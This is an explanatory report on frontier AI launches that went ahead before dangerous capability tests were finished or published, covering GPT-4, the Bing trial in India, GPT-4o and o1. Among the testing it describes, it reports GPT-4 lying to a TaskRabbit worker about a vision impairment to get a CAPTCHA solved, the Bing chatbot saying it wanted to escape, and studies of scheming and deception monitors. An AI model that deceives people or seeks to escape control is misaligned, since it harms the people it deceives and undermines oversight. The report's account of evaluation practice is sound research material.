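# Frontier AI launches that came before dangerous capability tests were finished or published

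## What testing must do to decide a launch

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time, such as OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Their developers say that they test each new model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, and that they would hold a model back if the results were bad enough. These tests, usually called dangerous capability evaluations, check whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons, with cyberattacks or by acting on its own. Most large developers have also published a safety framework, a written policy on which capabilities they test for and what they do when a model has one of them.

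Outsiders have found it hard to tell whether test results affect launch decisions. Between 2023 and 2026, companies launched some models after a few days of testing, some after testing an earlier version, and others weeks before publishing any results. The launch is the first day the public or paying customers can use a model, even if the company labels it a preview or an experiment.

### From a test score to a threshold

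Testers can't measure the harm itself, since nobody will let a model help with a real weapon as a test. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual alternative, which is to test the model on proxy tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity. Testers use the scores to judge whether the model is close to a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which a safety framework requires stronger safeguards or a hold.

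OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company's first safety framework, describes a sample test for biological risk. Some participants try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent using only a search engine, while others use a search engine and a GPT model. Testers then compare the accuracy and completeness of the instructions. If the model's users do no better, OpenAI would rate the biological risk "low". It would rate the risk "high" if the model helped enough that someone who had taken an introductory undergraduate biology course could create a biological threat.

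Cyber tests can come closer to real attacks. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark in which a model must turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have met those flaws in its training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser. Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it found unknown flaws in both and chained them into working attacks. From these results, OpenAI concluded that Astra had crossed its written "Critical" threshold, which a model meets if it can, among other things, find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems without human help.

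Autonomy is the vaguest of the areas. OpenAI's sample tests from 2023 include renting server space, completing jobs on the freelance website Fiverr and breaking through the security around the model's own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). More recent thresholds concern AI research. Anthropic applied one in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's tests and safeguards. It asked whether AI had produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's development work, and its internal measures showed no such doubling.

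Deciding from test scores whether a model has reached a capability threshold always involves judgement. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced the 2023 version, gives automated tests "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI picks beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached the real threshold. Staff compile the scores into a report, and an internal Safety Advisory Group weighs them with everything else it knows, including how sound the tests were. DeepMind's researchers point out that a threshold about "meaningfully" helping an amateur means little until someone puts a number on "meaningfully". Developers therefore often set an alert level below the threshold, leaving a buffer measured in months or additional computing power.

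A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one, because a model that fails a dangerous task may only have lacked the right prompt or tool. Getting a model to show its full ability in a test is called elicitation, and *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling when it is complete. OpenAI accepts this and treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers therefore sometimes can't tell whether a model has a dangerous capability. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, several developers announced in 2025 that a new model had set off early warnings or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold.

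### Four conditions for a gate

A gate is a test that a model must pass before launch and whose result can delay, change or stop the launch. Plenty of useful tests are not gates. For a test to be one, four things have to hold:

1. The testers examined the version that users will receive, or the company has shown that the two versions are equivalent.
2. The results exist before the company decides to launch.
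3. The company has fixed in advance which result stops the launch.
4. Someone has the power to stop it.

The first condition matters because a model keeps changing until shortly before launch. Developers save versions of it, called checkpoints, at intervals, and the one users get is the release checkpoint. Most late changes happen in post-training, which comes after the main training run and shapes how a model follows instructions, reasons and refuses requests. Testers may therefore have an older checkpoint than the one released, as OpenAI (2024) disclosed about its o1 model.

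The model tested for dangerous capabilities need not be identical to the released one, as long as it is at least as capable. OpenAI's 2023 framework calls for testing specially tuned versions without safeguards, because refusals hide what a model can do. Tests of the safeguards themselves, however, have to use the settings that users will face. For its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested several variants of the model, all built on one checkpoint. An early variant, with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated variant that refused every request. The variants with full production safeguards had refused throughout.

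The rule should be fixed early because people argue differently once they know the result. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends that experts set the threshold while they design the test, and gives the example of raising an alarm if a model can write code that spreads through a network and does damage in 10% of attempts. Writing down that threshold beforehand leaves little room to argue about a result of 14%, which people with a launch date to meet might otherwise find reassuring.

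Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's safety framework, as saying that the framework's original form created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky added that he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. His remark still bears on gates in general, because stricter consequences for crossing a threshold give a company a stronger motive to find that its model hasn't crossed it.

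Company leaders have kept the power to stop a launch. Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse the decision. Leadership may also decide without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a launch by delaying. The passages of Anthropic's policy collected in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) give the final decision to the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, who then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. These arrangements formally count as a gate, but the people who can stop a launch also answer for the revenue lost by stopping it.

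Testing can decide a launch without being published, because a company could meet all four conditions in secret. It could also publish a long report on tests that had no bearing on its decision. But outsiders must rely mostly on what companies publish to judge whether the conditions held. They need to know which checkpoint the testers had, when the results came in, what the rule was and who applied it. Rules also change between launches. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, and readers can notice such changes only if the thresholds are published.

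### Four dates

Much of this depends on the order of four dates: the end of testing, the decision to launch, the launch, and the publication of safety results. The publication lag is the number of days from launch to the first published results.

Suppose a company plans to launch a model on 24 March and gives its testers the release checkpoint on 3 March. The testers have a test window (the time testers get with a model before launch) of 14 days, in which they run a biology trial. The company's written rule is to hold back the launch if novices using the model complete 30% or more of the trial's tasks.

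| What the test amounts to | End of testing | Decision | Launch | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate | 17 March | 20 March | 24 March | 24 March |
| Formality | 17 March | 10 March | 24 March | 24 March |
| Unverifiable | 17 March | 20 March | 24 March | 12 May |

Suppose the novices complete 34% of the tasks. If the executives meet on 20 March, they have the result, and the rule requires them to hold the launch. If they meet on 10 March, they commit to the launch halfway through the test window, a week before the result arrives. They can still reverse the decision in the seven days left, but they have to undo a commitment that staff and customers are already acting on. In the calendar with the May publication, the test served its purpose, but for the 49 days before publication no outsider could distinguish it from a formality or from no test at all. The report of 12 May resolves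 this only if it gives the first two dates. Had the company launched on 12 March, before the trial ended, the result could have led to a patch or a withdrawal, but it could not have held back the launch.

If the novices complete 12%, the model launches on 24 March in all three calendars. Only a bad result shows whether a test can stop a launch, and for years there were few. As late as April 2025, OpenAI wrote that in its tests so far, even its most advanced models, without safeguards, had not been capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology or cybersecurity. A long run of launches that went ahead is therefore poor evidence of whether testing could have stopped them.

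Some launch timelines are partly public. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026 and delivered preliminary findings on 30 October and a final report on 13 November. OpenAI launched the model and published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on 17 November. OpenAI had SecureBio's full report when it decided to launch only if it made that decision in the four days before launch.

### What companies had promised

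Several leading companies made the first set of public promises in July 2023, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*. They promised to have internal and external testers examine every major new model more powerful than those already released, including for biological, chemical and cyberattack risks and the model's ability to copy itself. They also promised to publish reports on these releases, including any safety test results they could responsibly disclose. The document sets no threshold, specifies no result that would stop a launch and gives no deadline for the reports.

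OpenAI went further on 18 December 2023 with a framework that rated each model "low", "medium", "high" or "critical" in four areas: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and autonomy. It rated models with and without safeguards, and OpenAI could deploy only those rated "medium" or below with them. A model rated "high" without safeguards could therefore still launch if safeguards lowered its rating, and OpenAI noted that limiting access to trusted parties might count as a safeguard. Of all the early promises, this came closest to making launches depend on test results, because it fixed the rule in advance and named who would decide.

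In May 2024, 16 companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to assess risks before deployment, to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company would set its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusted. The companies also promised public transparency, except where it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The commitments do not require companies to assess the exact version of a model they release, or to publish the results by a set date.

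OpenAI (2025) restated the "medium" rule that February and replaced it on 15 April. Under the new version, it may deploy a model with "High" capability once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. The new version drops the second rating, which safeguards had to bring down to a named level, and leaves the advisory group and the leadership to judge whether safeguards suffice. It also lets OpenAI relax its safeguards in response to a rival, but only if this adds no meaningful risk overall, OpenAI says so publicly and it remains more protective than the rival. Fortune (2025) described this change more broadly, reporting that OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

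Government schemes remain partly voluntary. In August 2026 the White House finalised a framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models, but companies can choose not to take part, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. However, laws in force from 2026 made part of the promise to publish a legal duty.

### Who says a test took place

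Evidence about testing comes from the companies, from their staff and from outside testers. Each group knows different things.

A system card is usually the most detailed source and the easiest to hold a company to, because the company signs it. It is good evidence of scores and the methods behind them, but weaker evidence of what the company chose to leave out. The card for o1, for example, mentions that the US and UK government institutes tested a version of the model but omits their results. A spokesperson's assurance is much weaker evidence than a card. *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* (Nolan and Kahn, 2025) reported that Google said it had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, when it had not yet published a card. The statement may well have been true, but readers could not check it.

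Staff who speak anonymously to reporters can reveal what system cards tend to omit, especially internal schedules. This is how the public learned that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a single week. Anonymous staff may know only their own part of the company, and some have grievances, so one person's account supports a suspicion at most. The evidence is much stronger when several people agree on a date, or when the company confirms the date but disputes its importance.

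Outside testers have less reason than the developer to make a model look good, but they depend on the developer for access, time and the choice of checkpoint. Careful testers state the limits of their work. In another report on OpenAI models, SecureBio wrote that it had not systematically assessed whether users could trick the models out of their safeguards, and so could not tell whether the safeguards would hold against a determined user. OpenAI promised in 2023 that qualified independent parties would audit its scores, at intervals set by its own advisory group or its leaders. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, doesn't need a developer's invitation for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It runs its benchmarks on each new release and publishes every result, which makes the tracker a useful check on a developer's claims. But because these models are already on sale, the results come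 too late to delay the launch.

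## 2022 to May 2024: From six months of tests for GPT-4 to one week for GPT-4o

GPT-4 is the usual baseline for judging later test windows, because OpenAI held it for months before releasing it under that name. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) gives August 2022 as the end of training. In its launch post of 14 March 2023, the company described six months of work on making the model safer and better aligned. OpenAI had no safety framework then, and AI companies made their promises to the White House four months later. OpenAI could learn a lot about GPT-4 from the tests, but it had not publicly named any result that would stop the launch.

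### What testers did with GPT-4

Much of the work was red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave so that the developer can fix the problem before others find it. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* (2023), OpenAI gave researchers and industry professionals in chemical, biological and nuclear risk access to early versions of GPT-4. Another tester, the technology and human rights researcher Roya Pakzad, used English and Farsi prompts to look for gender, racial and religious bias, including in what the model wrote about head coverings (Financial Times, 2023).

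Sherwood News spoke to several of OpenAI's red-teamers, most of whom found the testing robust and believed the company took safety seriously. One was Nathan Labenz, who worked with a pre-release version, "GPT-4-early", and later published his instructions. OpenAI had urged testers to go beyond existing uses and explore the model's new capabilities.

They worried more about what would come after the tests. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia who was on the red team, told the Financial Times that the system he had tested was "frozen", with no memory and no way to learn, and asked what would happen once it had internet access. OpenAI was by then connecting GPT-4 to outside services through plug-ins. The company said it had tested the plug-ins before launching them and would keep updating the model. That may well be true, but the six months of testing covered the model and not everything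 OpenAI attached to it within weeks of the launch.

One outside group, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), tested GPT-4 for something close to what companies now call autonomy. ARC, a nonprofit whose evaluation team later became the independent evaluator METR, connected the model to a simple program that let it run code, reason in steps and hand work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a system, given a little money and a cloud account, could earn more, set up further copies and make itself more robust. It also tried the model on individual tasks, such as a phishing attack on a particular person. In one task, the model got a worker on the freelance site TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC concluded from these preliminary experiments that the versions it tested were ineffective at replicating on their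 own.

OpenAI disclosed in the system card that ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4. It added that the released model had improvements in areas that had limited the earlier versions, such as a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and better problem-solving. ARC also couldn't fine-tune the model, meaning train it further on the tasks in question. OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgment of these abilities in the released GPT-4 would require ARC to test the deployed version and do its own fine-tuning.

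Even with months available, the most relevant outside test covered an older and weaker model. This matters less if that model was nowhere near copying itself, because a somewhat better version would probably have failed too, and nothing learned about GPT-4 since suggests otherwise. But OpenAI launched the better version before anyone had checked whether it could copy itself.

### Users in India

The testing period also looks shorter when measured to the date the public first got the model. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, opened a preview of a new Bing search engine with a built-in chatbot on 7 February 2023, and confirmed on 14 March that the chatbot had been running on GPT-4. Members of the public had therefore been using a version of the model for five weeks when OpenAI published its system card.

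During the preview, the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a long exchange with the chatbot. According to Fortune (2023), it called itself Sydney, said it wanted to escape the search engine and declared its love for him. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service* relayed a report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft against launching so soon. Long conversations seemed to cause most of the problems, so Microsoft limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages per day. Six months of work on GPT-4 had not prevented these problems, at least in the version Microsoft was running.

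Some users may have had GPT-4 even earlier. Fortune found that a user in India had reported strange behaviour by the Bing chatbot on 23 November 2022, 111 days before OpenAI launched GPT-4. Microsoft told Semafor in February 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, using "earlier models". Microsoft was describing the start of the trial, and its statement doesn't establish which model the chatbot was using two years later.

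In June 2024, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked in OpenAI's governance division, spoke to the New York Times. In the version of the article carried by the NZ Herald, he said that OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint deployment safety board, whose job was to check each new model for serious dangers before launch. He said Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022, and some OpenAI employees believed it contained the unreleased GPT-4. People had told him that Microsoft did not have the board's approval. He also thought the companies' safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down.

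Kokotajlo's claim was weak evidence, since he was passing on what colleagues believed and what others had told him. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* noted that Microsoft denied it and that it was the only specific complaint Kokotajlo had made in the article. Microsoft then changed its account. In a letter to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, US Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote that Microsoft had reversed course after press scrutiny, and referred to its "admission" that it had used an early version of GPT-4 in India before the safety approval.

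Sworn evidence followed in 2026, in the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Musk, a co-founder and funder of the organisation, claimed that its leaders had abandoned its charitable mission. *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* (2026) reported the testimony of Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and later worked on its AGI readiness team (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is the hypothetical human-level AI that OpenAI set out to build). Campbell told the court that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she was concerned about the precedent because OpenAI needed safety processes that people followed reliably before the technology became more powerful.

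Campbell testified for Musk's side but conceded points that helped OpenAI, including that in her "speculative opinion" its approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's AI company. Her testimony and Microsoft's reversal make it fairly safe to say that the chatbot trial took place without the board's approval. It is much less clear how many people used the chatbot and how close its model was to the GPT-4 of March 2023.

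The two companies already had a rule against this. In its description of the joint board, Microsoft dates the processes to 2021 and says the companies had together defined capability thresholds. A model that reached one needed a review before its first release or its "downstream deployment", that is, its use in another product. Microsoft adds that the board reviewed GPT-4. This is consistent with the Indian trial if the review came after the trial had begun, too late to keep the model from its first users.

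### GPT-4 Turbo and the safety board

The trial also brought out a dispute over a later model. In a video deposition reported by TechYes (2026), Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided the model did not need to go through the deployment safety board. Asked whether he had been telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel.

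The model was apparently GPT-4 Turbo, a successor to GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. According to the Piedmont Exedra, Musk's lawyer Steven Molo claimed that Altman had released it without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. Molo asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and Musk's paid expert on nonprofit governance, about this conduct. Schizer said that a board could not accept it even if the model turned out to be safe. He had been asked to assume Molo's account was true, so his testimony is not evidence for it.

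The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, from October 2025, also adds little. Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo before they dismissed Altman in November 2023. One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about Kwon's opinion of the board. Sutskever testified that all the screenshots in that section came from Murati and that he had never spoken to Kwon about the matter. He didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the board. Asked whether Altman had supported or opposed a review, he said he had once thought he knew, but only second-hand.

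This leaves Murati as the main witness. She was under oath and in a position to know what Altman had told her and what Kwon thought. If true, her account establishes that Altman misdescribed the legal advice, but not that the model skipped its review.

The outcome of the case doesn't settle who was right about the safety board either. After a three-week trial, the advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its verdict and dismissed Musk's claims, as KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Musk planned to appeal. His claims were about OpenAI's mission and money, so the court could reject them without deciding the safety board question.

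Tasha McCauley, who sat on OpenAI's board until November 2023, testified about a related problem. The nonprofit board was supposed to oversee the company but relied mainly on what executives reported. She said the directors had little confidence that this information let them make informed decisions, and that Altman had not told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT. A month after she left, OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework gave the board the right to reverse launch decisions, which it can use only for launches it knows about.

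### The GPT-4o calendar

GPT-4o handles text, images and sound in a single model. It was the first big launch under OpenAI's framework of December 2023, so it gave the first real chance to see how the company's written rules worked under a deadline. Most of what is known about its testing comes from a Washington Post investigation of July 2024, which the Sun Journal reprinted. The Post relied on four anonymous sources. Three were people familiar with the matter, and the fourth was a member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, who spoke as a representative of OpenAI.

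OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date. In April the representative realised that time for testing would be tight and went to company leaders, including Murati. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the tests turned up anything alarming.

A few weeks before the launch, the team began dry runs so it could start testing as soon as it received the final model. It booked human evaluators in several cities, at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars. The team also warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have only limited time to analyse the results. Before testing of the model had begun, OpenAI invited employees to a launch party at one of its San Francisco offices.

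The tests then took a single week. OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, one day before Google opened its annual developer conference.

The Post's sources and the company agreed on nearly all of these facts but disagreed about what they meant. Some members of the safety team thought the party invitation illustrated the problem, because OpenAI was planning to celebrate a launch before it knew whether the launch was safe. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. Employees had complained about the compressed schedule at the time. They had expected GPT-4o to pass, but many were dismayed that OpenAI had treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

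The preparedness team's representative said a week had been enough to complete the tests and denied that the team had skirted them. But he accepted that the timing had been "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he told the Post. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She said OpenAI had run extensive internal and external tests, had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work, and would allow more time in future. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that testers of later models had again been given only days.

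The Post also quoted two former employees, whose remarks are consistent with its account of the GPT-4o tests but are not evidence about them. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on the long-term risks of advanced AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", but he was writing about the company in general. William Saunders, a research engineer, had spoken of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date, but he had left in February, before the GPT-4o test week.

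A better reason to take the staff's criticism seriously is that OpenAI's representative conceded most of it. He disagreed about whether the testing was sufficient, and his case was reasonable. A team that has rehearsed its tests, booked its evaluators and examined an earlier version can learn more from a week with the final model than a team starting from nothing. But the schedule left very little time to follow up on unexpected results. An odd result might need a second experiment with a different prompt, tool or group of participants, and the advisory group would then have had to read the new result in whatever time remained.

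### A gate on the version

The fallback plan was an attempt to keep testing meaningful with the launch date already fixed. A bad result late in testing usually delays a launch. Under this plan, OpenAI could still launch in May after a bad result, and would use the test results to choose which version of GPT-4o to release.

To that extent it was a gate. The leaders accepted it in April, before anyone knew the scores, and the team had tested the substitute in advance. It probably also made honest reporting easier, because a tester with bad news would only have to ask executives to ship a slightly older model, not to cancel an event.

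The representative described the trigger as an "alarming" finding but did not give a number. The framework's formal limit of "medium" still applied, but a result might seriously worry the testers without reaching "high", and somebody would then have had to decide quickly whether it was alarming enough.

The plan also depended on the tests producing a clear answer in time. An unfinished or ambiguous test would not have warned of a danger. With a week of testing and an advisory group short of time, an inconclusive result was perhaps the most likely problem, and the plan as the Post described it did not cover that case.

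Falling back to an earlier version of GPT-4o would have worked best for problems that post-training may introduce late, such as a greater willingness to answer dangerous questions, and these are the easiest to fix. But a model's knowledge of biology or chemistry comes largely from its main training run. If the final GPT-4o had shown a serious ability in either field, the version just before it would probably have had much of the same ability, whatever its earlier tests had found. For this worse kind of problem, OpenAI would have had to delay the launch to test the older version again, more thoroughly.

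### What OpenAI published in August

On launch day OpenAI published a one-sentence summary of its results, saying that GPT-4o did not score above "medium" in any of the framework's areas. The detailed results came 87 days later in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated 8 August. GPT-4's detailed card had appeared on the day of its official launch. Millions of people used GPT-4o before outsiders could see its score in any area.

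OpenAI tested the model's abilities in four areas throughout development, with a "final sweep" before launch. This fits the representative's description, in which testers had already examined an earlier version and spent the last week on the final one.

| Area | What testers did | What they found | Rating before safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Gave the model 172 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each | It solved 19% of those at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
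| Biological threats | Had experts and novices answer questions about creating a biological threat, using the internet, GPT-4o or a special version that did not refuse | Too little help to reach "medium"; 69% on a separate automated test of practical laboratory knowledge | Low |
| Persuasion | Compared the model's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers on political topics | No more persuasive overall, but better than the human writing in 3 of 12 cases | Medium, by a small margin |
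| Autonomy | Set it tasks needed to copy itself and obtain resources, in 100 trials | It completed none, though it managed some of the steps | Low |

These numbers are the best argument for OpenAI's side. In cybersecurity and autonomy, GPT-4o was so far from dangerous that another month of testing probably would not have changed the rating. Low scores can result from testers failing to draw out a model's full abilities, but OpenAI took some care to avoid this. It gave the model hacking tools and up to 30 rounds of using them on each attempt, and its biology study included a version trained to answer risky questions directly.

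Persuasion was the exception. The Safety Advisory Group recommended a rating of "borderline medium", and because the framework gave a model the highest rating it received in any area, GPT-4o was rated "medium" overall. OpenAI had registered the thresholds beforehand, so in this area alone outsiders know that it did not choose the cut-off after seeing the result. The rating was still one level below the one that would have blocked GPT-4o's release.

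The study of the model's voice was larger. It had more than 3,800 participants, all in US states with safe Senate races, and measured how far political audio clips and conversations moved their opinions. The model's clips had 78% of the effect of clips made by humans, and its conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with humans. When OpenAI surveyed participants again a week later, the effect had almost disappeared. OpenAI rated the voice "low". Because the follow-up came a week later and the final test window lasted only about a week, OpenAI must have carried out at least part of the study outside that window.

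External red-teaming ran on a different calendar. More than 100 people, who between them spoke 45 languages and came from 29 countries, worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, so the last of them finished more than six weeks after the launch. They worked in four phases:

- In the first phase, 10 people held single-turn conversations, in text and audio, with early checkpoints still in development.
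- In the second, 30 people tried checkpoints with early safeguards, which could now also take images.
- In the third, 65 people tested checkpoints and release candidates with improved safeguards.
- In the fourth, 65 people used final candidates through the voice feature of the iPhone app, as ordinary users would.

OpenAI did not date the phases separately, so it's impossible to say how many had finished by 13 May. Red-teaming of the version for software developers was still going on when the card came out.

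The late dates are less damning because OpenAI launched only the text output of GPT-4o in May and held back the new voice feature. The Decoder reported in July, in *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni*, that the company had moved the voice feature to the autumn because of continuing safety tests, disappointing users who had expected it at once. OpenAI did not delay the text version for testing. Testing also changed the voice feature itself. In rare cases the model had unintentionally imitated the voice of the person speaking to it, so OpenAI built a separate filter that ends the conversation when the model departs from its approved voices. The share of cases in which the model correctly refused to identify a speaker from a recording rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one.

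Outside tests of GPT-4o's autonomy also came after the text launch. METR ran a simple agent built on the model through 86 tasks in software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity, and general research and computer use, and found no significant increase in ability over GPT-4. Apollo Research, a British group that studies whether AI systems might deceive their developers, judged that the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, by which it meant an AI gaming its overseers to reach a goal. Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities.

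METR's findings suggest that OpenAI's autonomy rating for GPT-4o was right. But METR tested the model only after its launch, when the results could no longer delay it. In 2023, the people who became METR had tested GPT-4 before its official launch, though not in its final version.

On the same day in August, Warren and Trahan sent Altman their letter. They asked whether OpenAI had changed its process after the trial in India and the compressed tests of GPT-4o. They also requested a full account of every case in which a product had bypassed safety protocols, and a flowchart of the review showing who could veto a release and who could overrule the veto. OpenAI had been discussing early access to its next model with the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, and they asked whether the agreement would let the institute delay or halt a release. They set a deadline of 22 August. The GPT-4o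 card contains little of this information, and it doesn't include the date the advisory group met or how long it had.

### A later result on persuasion

In September 2024, Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal made a more serious claim in *Turning OpenAI Into a Real Business Is Tearing It Apart*. According to her sources, OpenAI's staff had nine days for the tests (two more than in the Post's account), worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work. Executives wanted to launch before Google's conference. The first results, based on incomplete data, indicated that the model was safe enough to launch. After the launch, further analysis found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standards for persuasion.

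The report's wording leaves open what "exceeded" meant. If it meant that the model had reached "high", OpenAI had launched something its own framework prohibited. If it meant that the text model had moved from "low" to "medium", the framework would have allowed the launch, and the finding would match the published card, in which the text version "marginally" crossed into "medium". OpenAI said on the day of the launch, and again in the card, that the model never rated above "medium".

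The second reading seems more likely, mainly because the published score was so close to the threshold. Three cases out of twelve made the difference, and a team with incomplete data could easily have had one or two of them wrong. This is still awkward for OpenAI, because it suggests that the company learned which side of the threshold its model fell on only after releasing it, and that this had no consequences because that threshold did not block a launch.

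In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son, and that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o to one week in order to launch before Google. Seven more lawsuits in November 2025 made similar allegations about the testing. OpenAI has denied that ChatGPT caused the death, and the Raine case was still pending at the start of 2026. OpenAI's representative confirmed the single week of testing to the Post. The Post did not report that months of testing had been planned, and in its account time was already short when the team began preparing in April.

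It's also doubtful that a longer test window would have caught the harm these families describe. None of the framework's four areas covered emotional dependence on a chatbot. During early testing, OpenAI had noticed some users expressing a bond with the model, for instance by saying "This is our last day together." It discussed the risk in a chapter on societal effects but didn't factor it into any rating. It called the examples apparently benign and promised further study.

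## December 2024: o1 and tests run on an earlier checkpoint

OpenAI's next flagship after GPT-4o was o1, a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. An early version, o1-preview, came out on 12 September 2024, and the full o1 followed on 5 December. OpenAI published a detailed system card for o1 on launch day, whereas GPT-4o's had come out 87 days after launch. But OpenAI had run the card's dangerous capability evaluations on an older checkpoint than the one it released, and a reader could easily miss this.

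On 17 December OpenAI launched an improved o1. Two days later it added a passage called "Scope of testing" to the card's web page, naming the checkpoints that had produced the results. In a footnote, OpenAI wrote that the card did not cover the 17 December model.

### The card before and after 19 December

The original PDF of 5 December mentioned an earlier checkpoint only in passing. Near the front, OpenAI wrote that numbers for the model in use "may vary slightly" from those in the card because of system updates and other factors. On page 15 of 49, introducing the dangerous capability evaluations, it said the o1 tested was a "near-final" model with its safety training in place. It also mentioned that METR had tested an earlier checkpoint. It did not explain how the near-final model differed from the released one.

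The passage of 19 December gave the two checkpoints names, "o1-near-final-checkpoint" and "o1-dec5-release", and assigned most of the tests to one or the other. Together with the rest of the page, it gives this picture:

| Tests | Version of o1 |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's tests of refusals, jailbreaks, hallucination and bias | Release checkpoint |
| Chain-of-thought safety | Release checkpoint |
| Questions in 14 languages besides English | Release checkpoint |
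| Dangerous capability evaluations | Near-final checkpoint |
| External red-teaming, including work by Apollo Research and Gray Swan | Near-final checkpoint |
| METR's autonomy tests | "An earlier checkpoint" |
| US and UK government institutes' tests | "A version" of o1 |
| Improved o1 of 17 December | No results in the card |

OpenAI was right to test refusals on the release checkpoint. But it ran the dangerous capability evaluations on a near-final checkpoint. That would have been adequate only if the near-final checkpoint was at least as capable as the released model, and it probably wasn't.

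It remains unclear which checkpoints some of the tests used. OpenAI lists its chain-of-thought tests under the release checkpoint, but its description of them concerns a different model. In the larger test, a monitor looked for deception in about 100,000 answers written by o1-preview. External red-teamers had "various snapshots" of o1 between October and early December, which is hard to reconcile with a single near-final checkpoint. The current page also labels the model in some of Apollo's examples "o1-redteam", a name that doesn't appear in the scope passage.

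OpenAI also changed at least one score, on StrongReject, a benchmark of resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals). In the PDF, o1 scored 0.72, well below o1-preview's 0.84. The current page lists o1-preview at 0.66, which makes o1 the more resistant of the two. The page's footnotes don't explain the change.

### Scores that went down

Outsiders noticed the problem because the new model did worse than the old one on several of OpenAI's own tests.

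| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking puzzles, high-school level | 50% | 46% |
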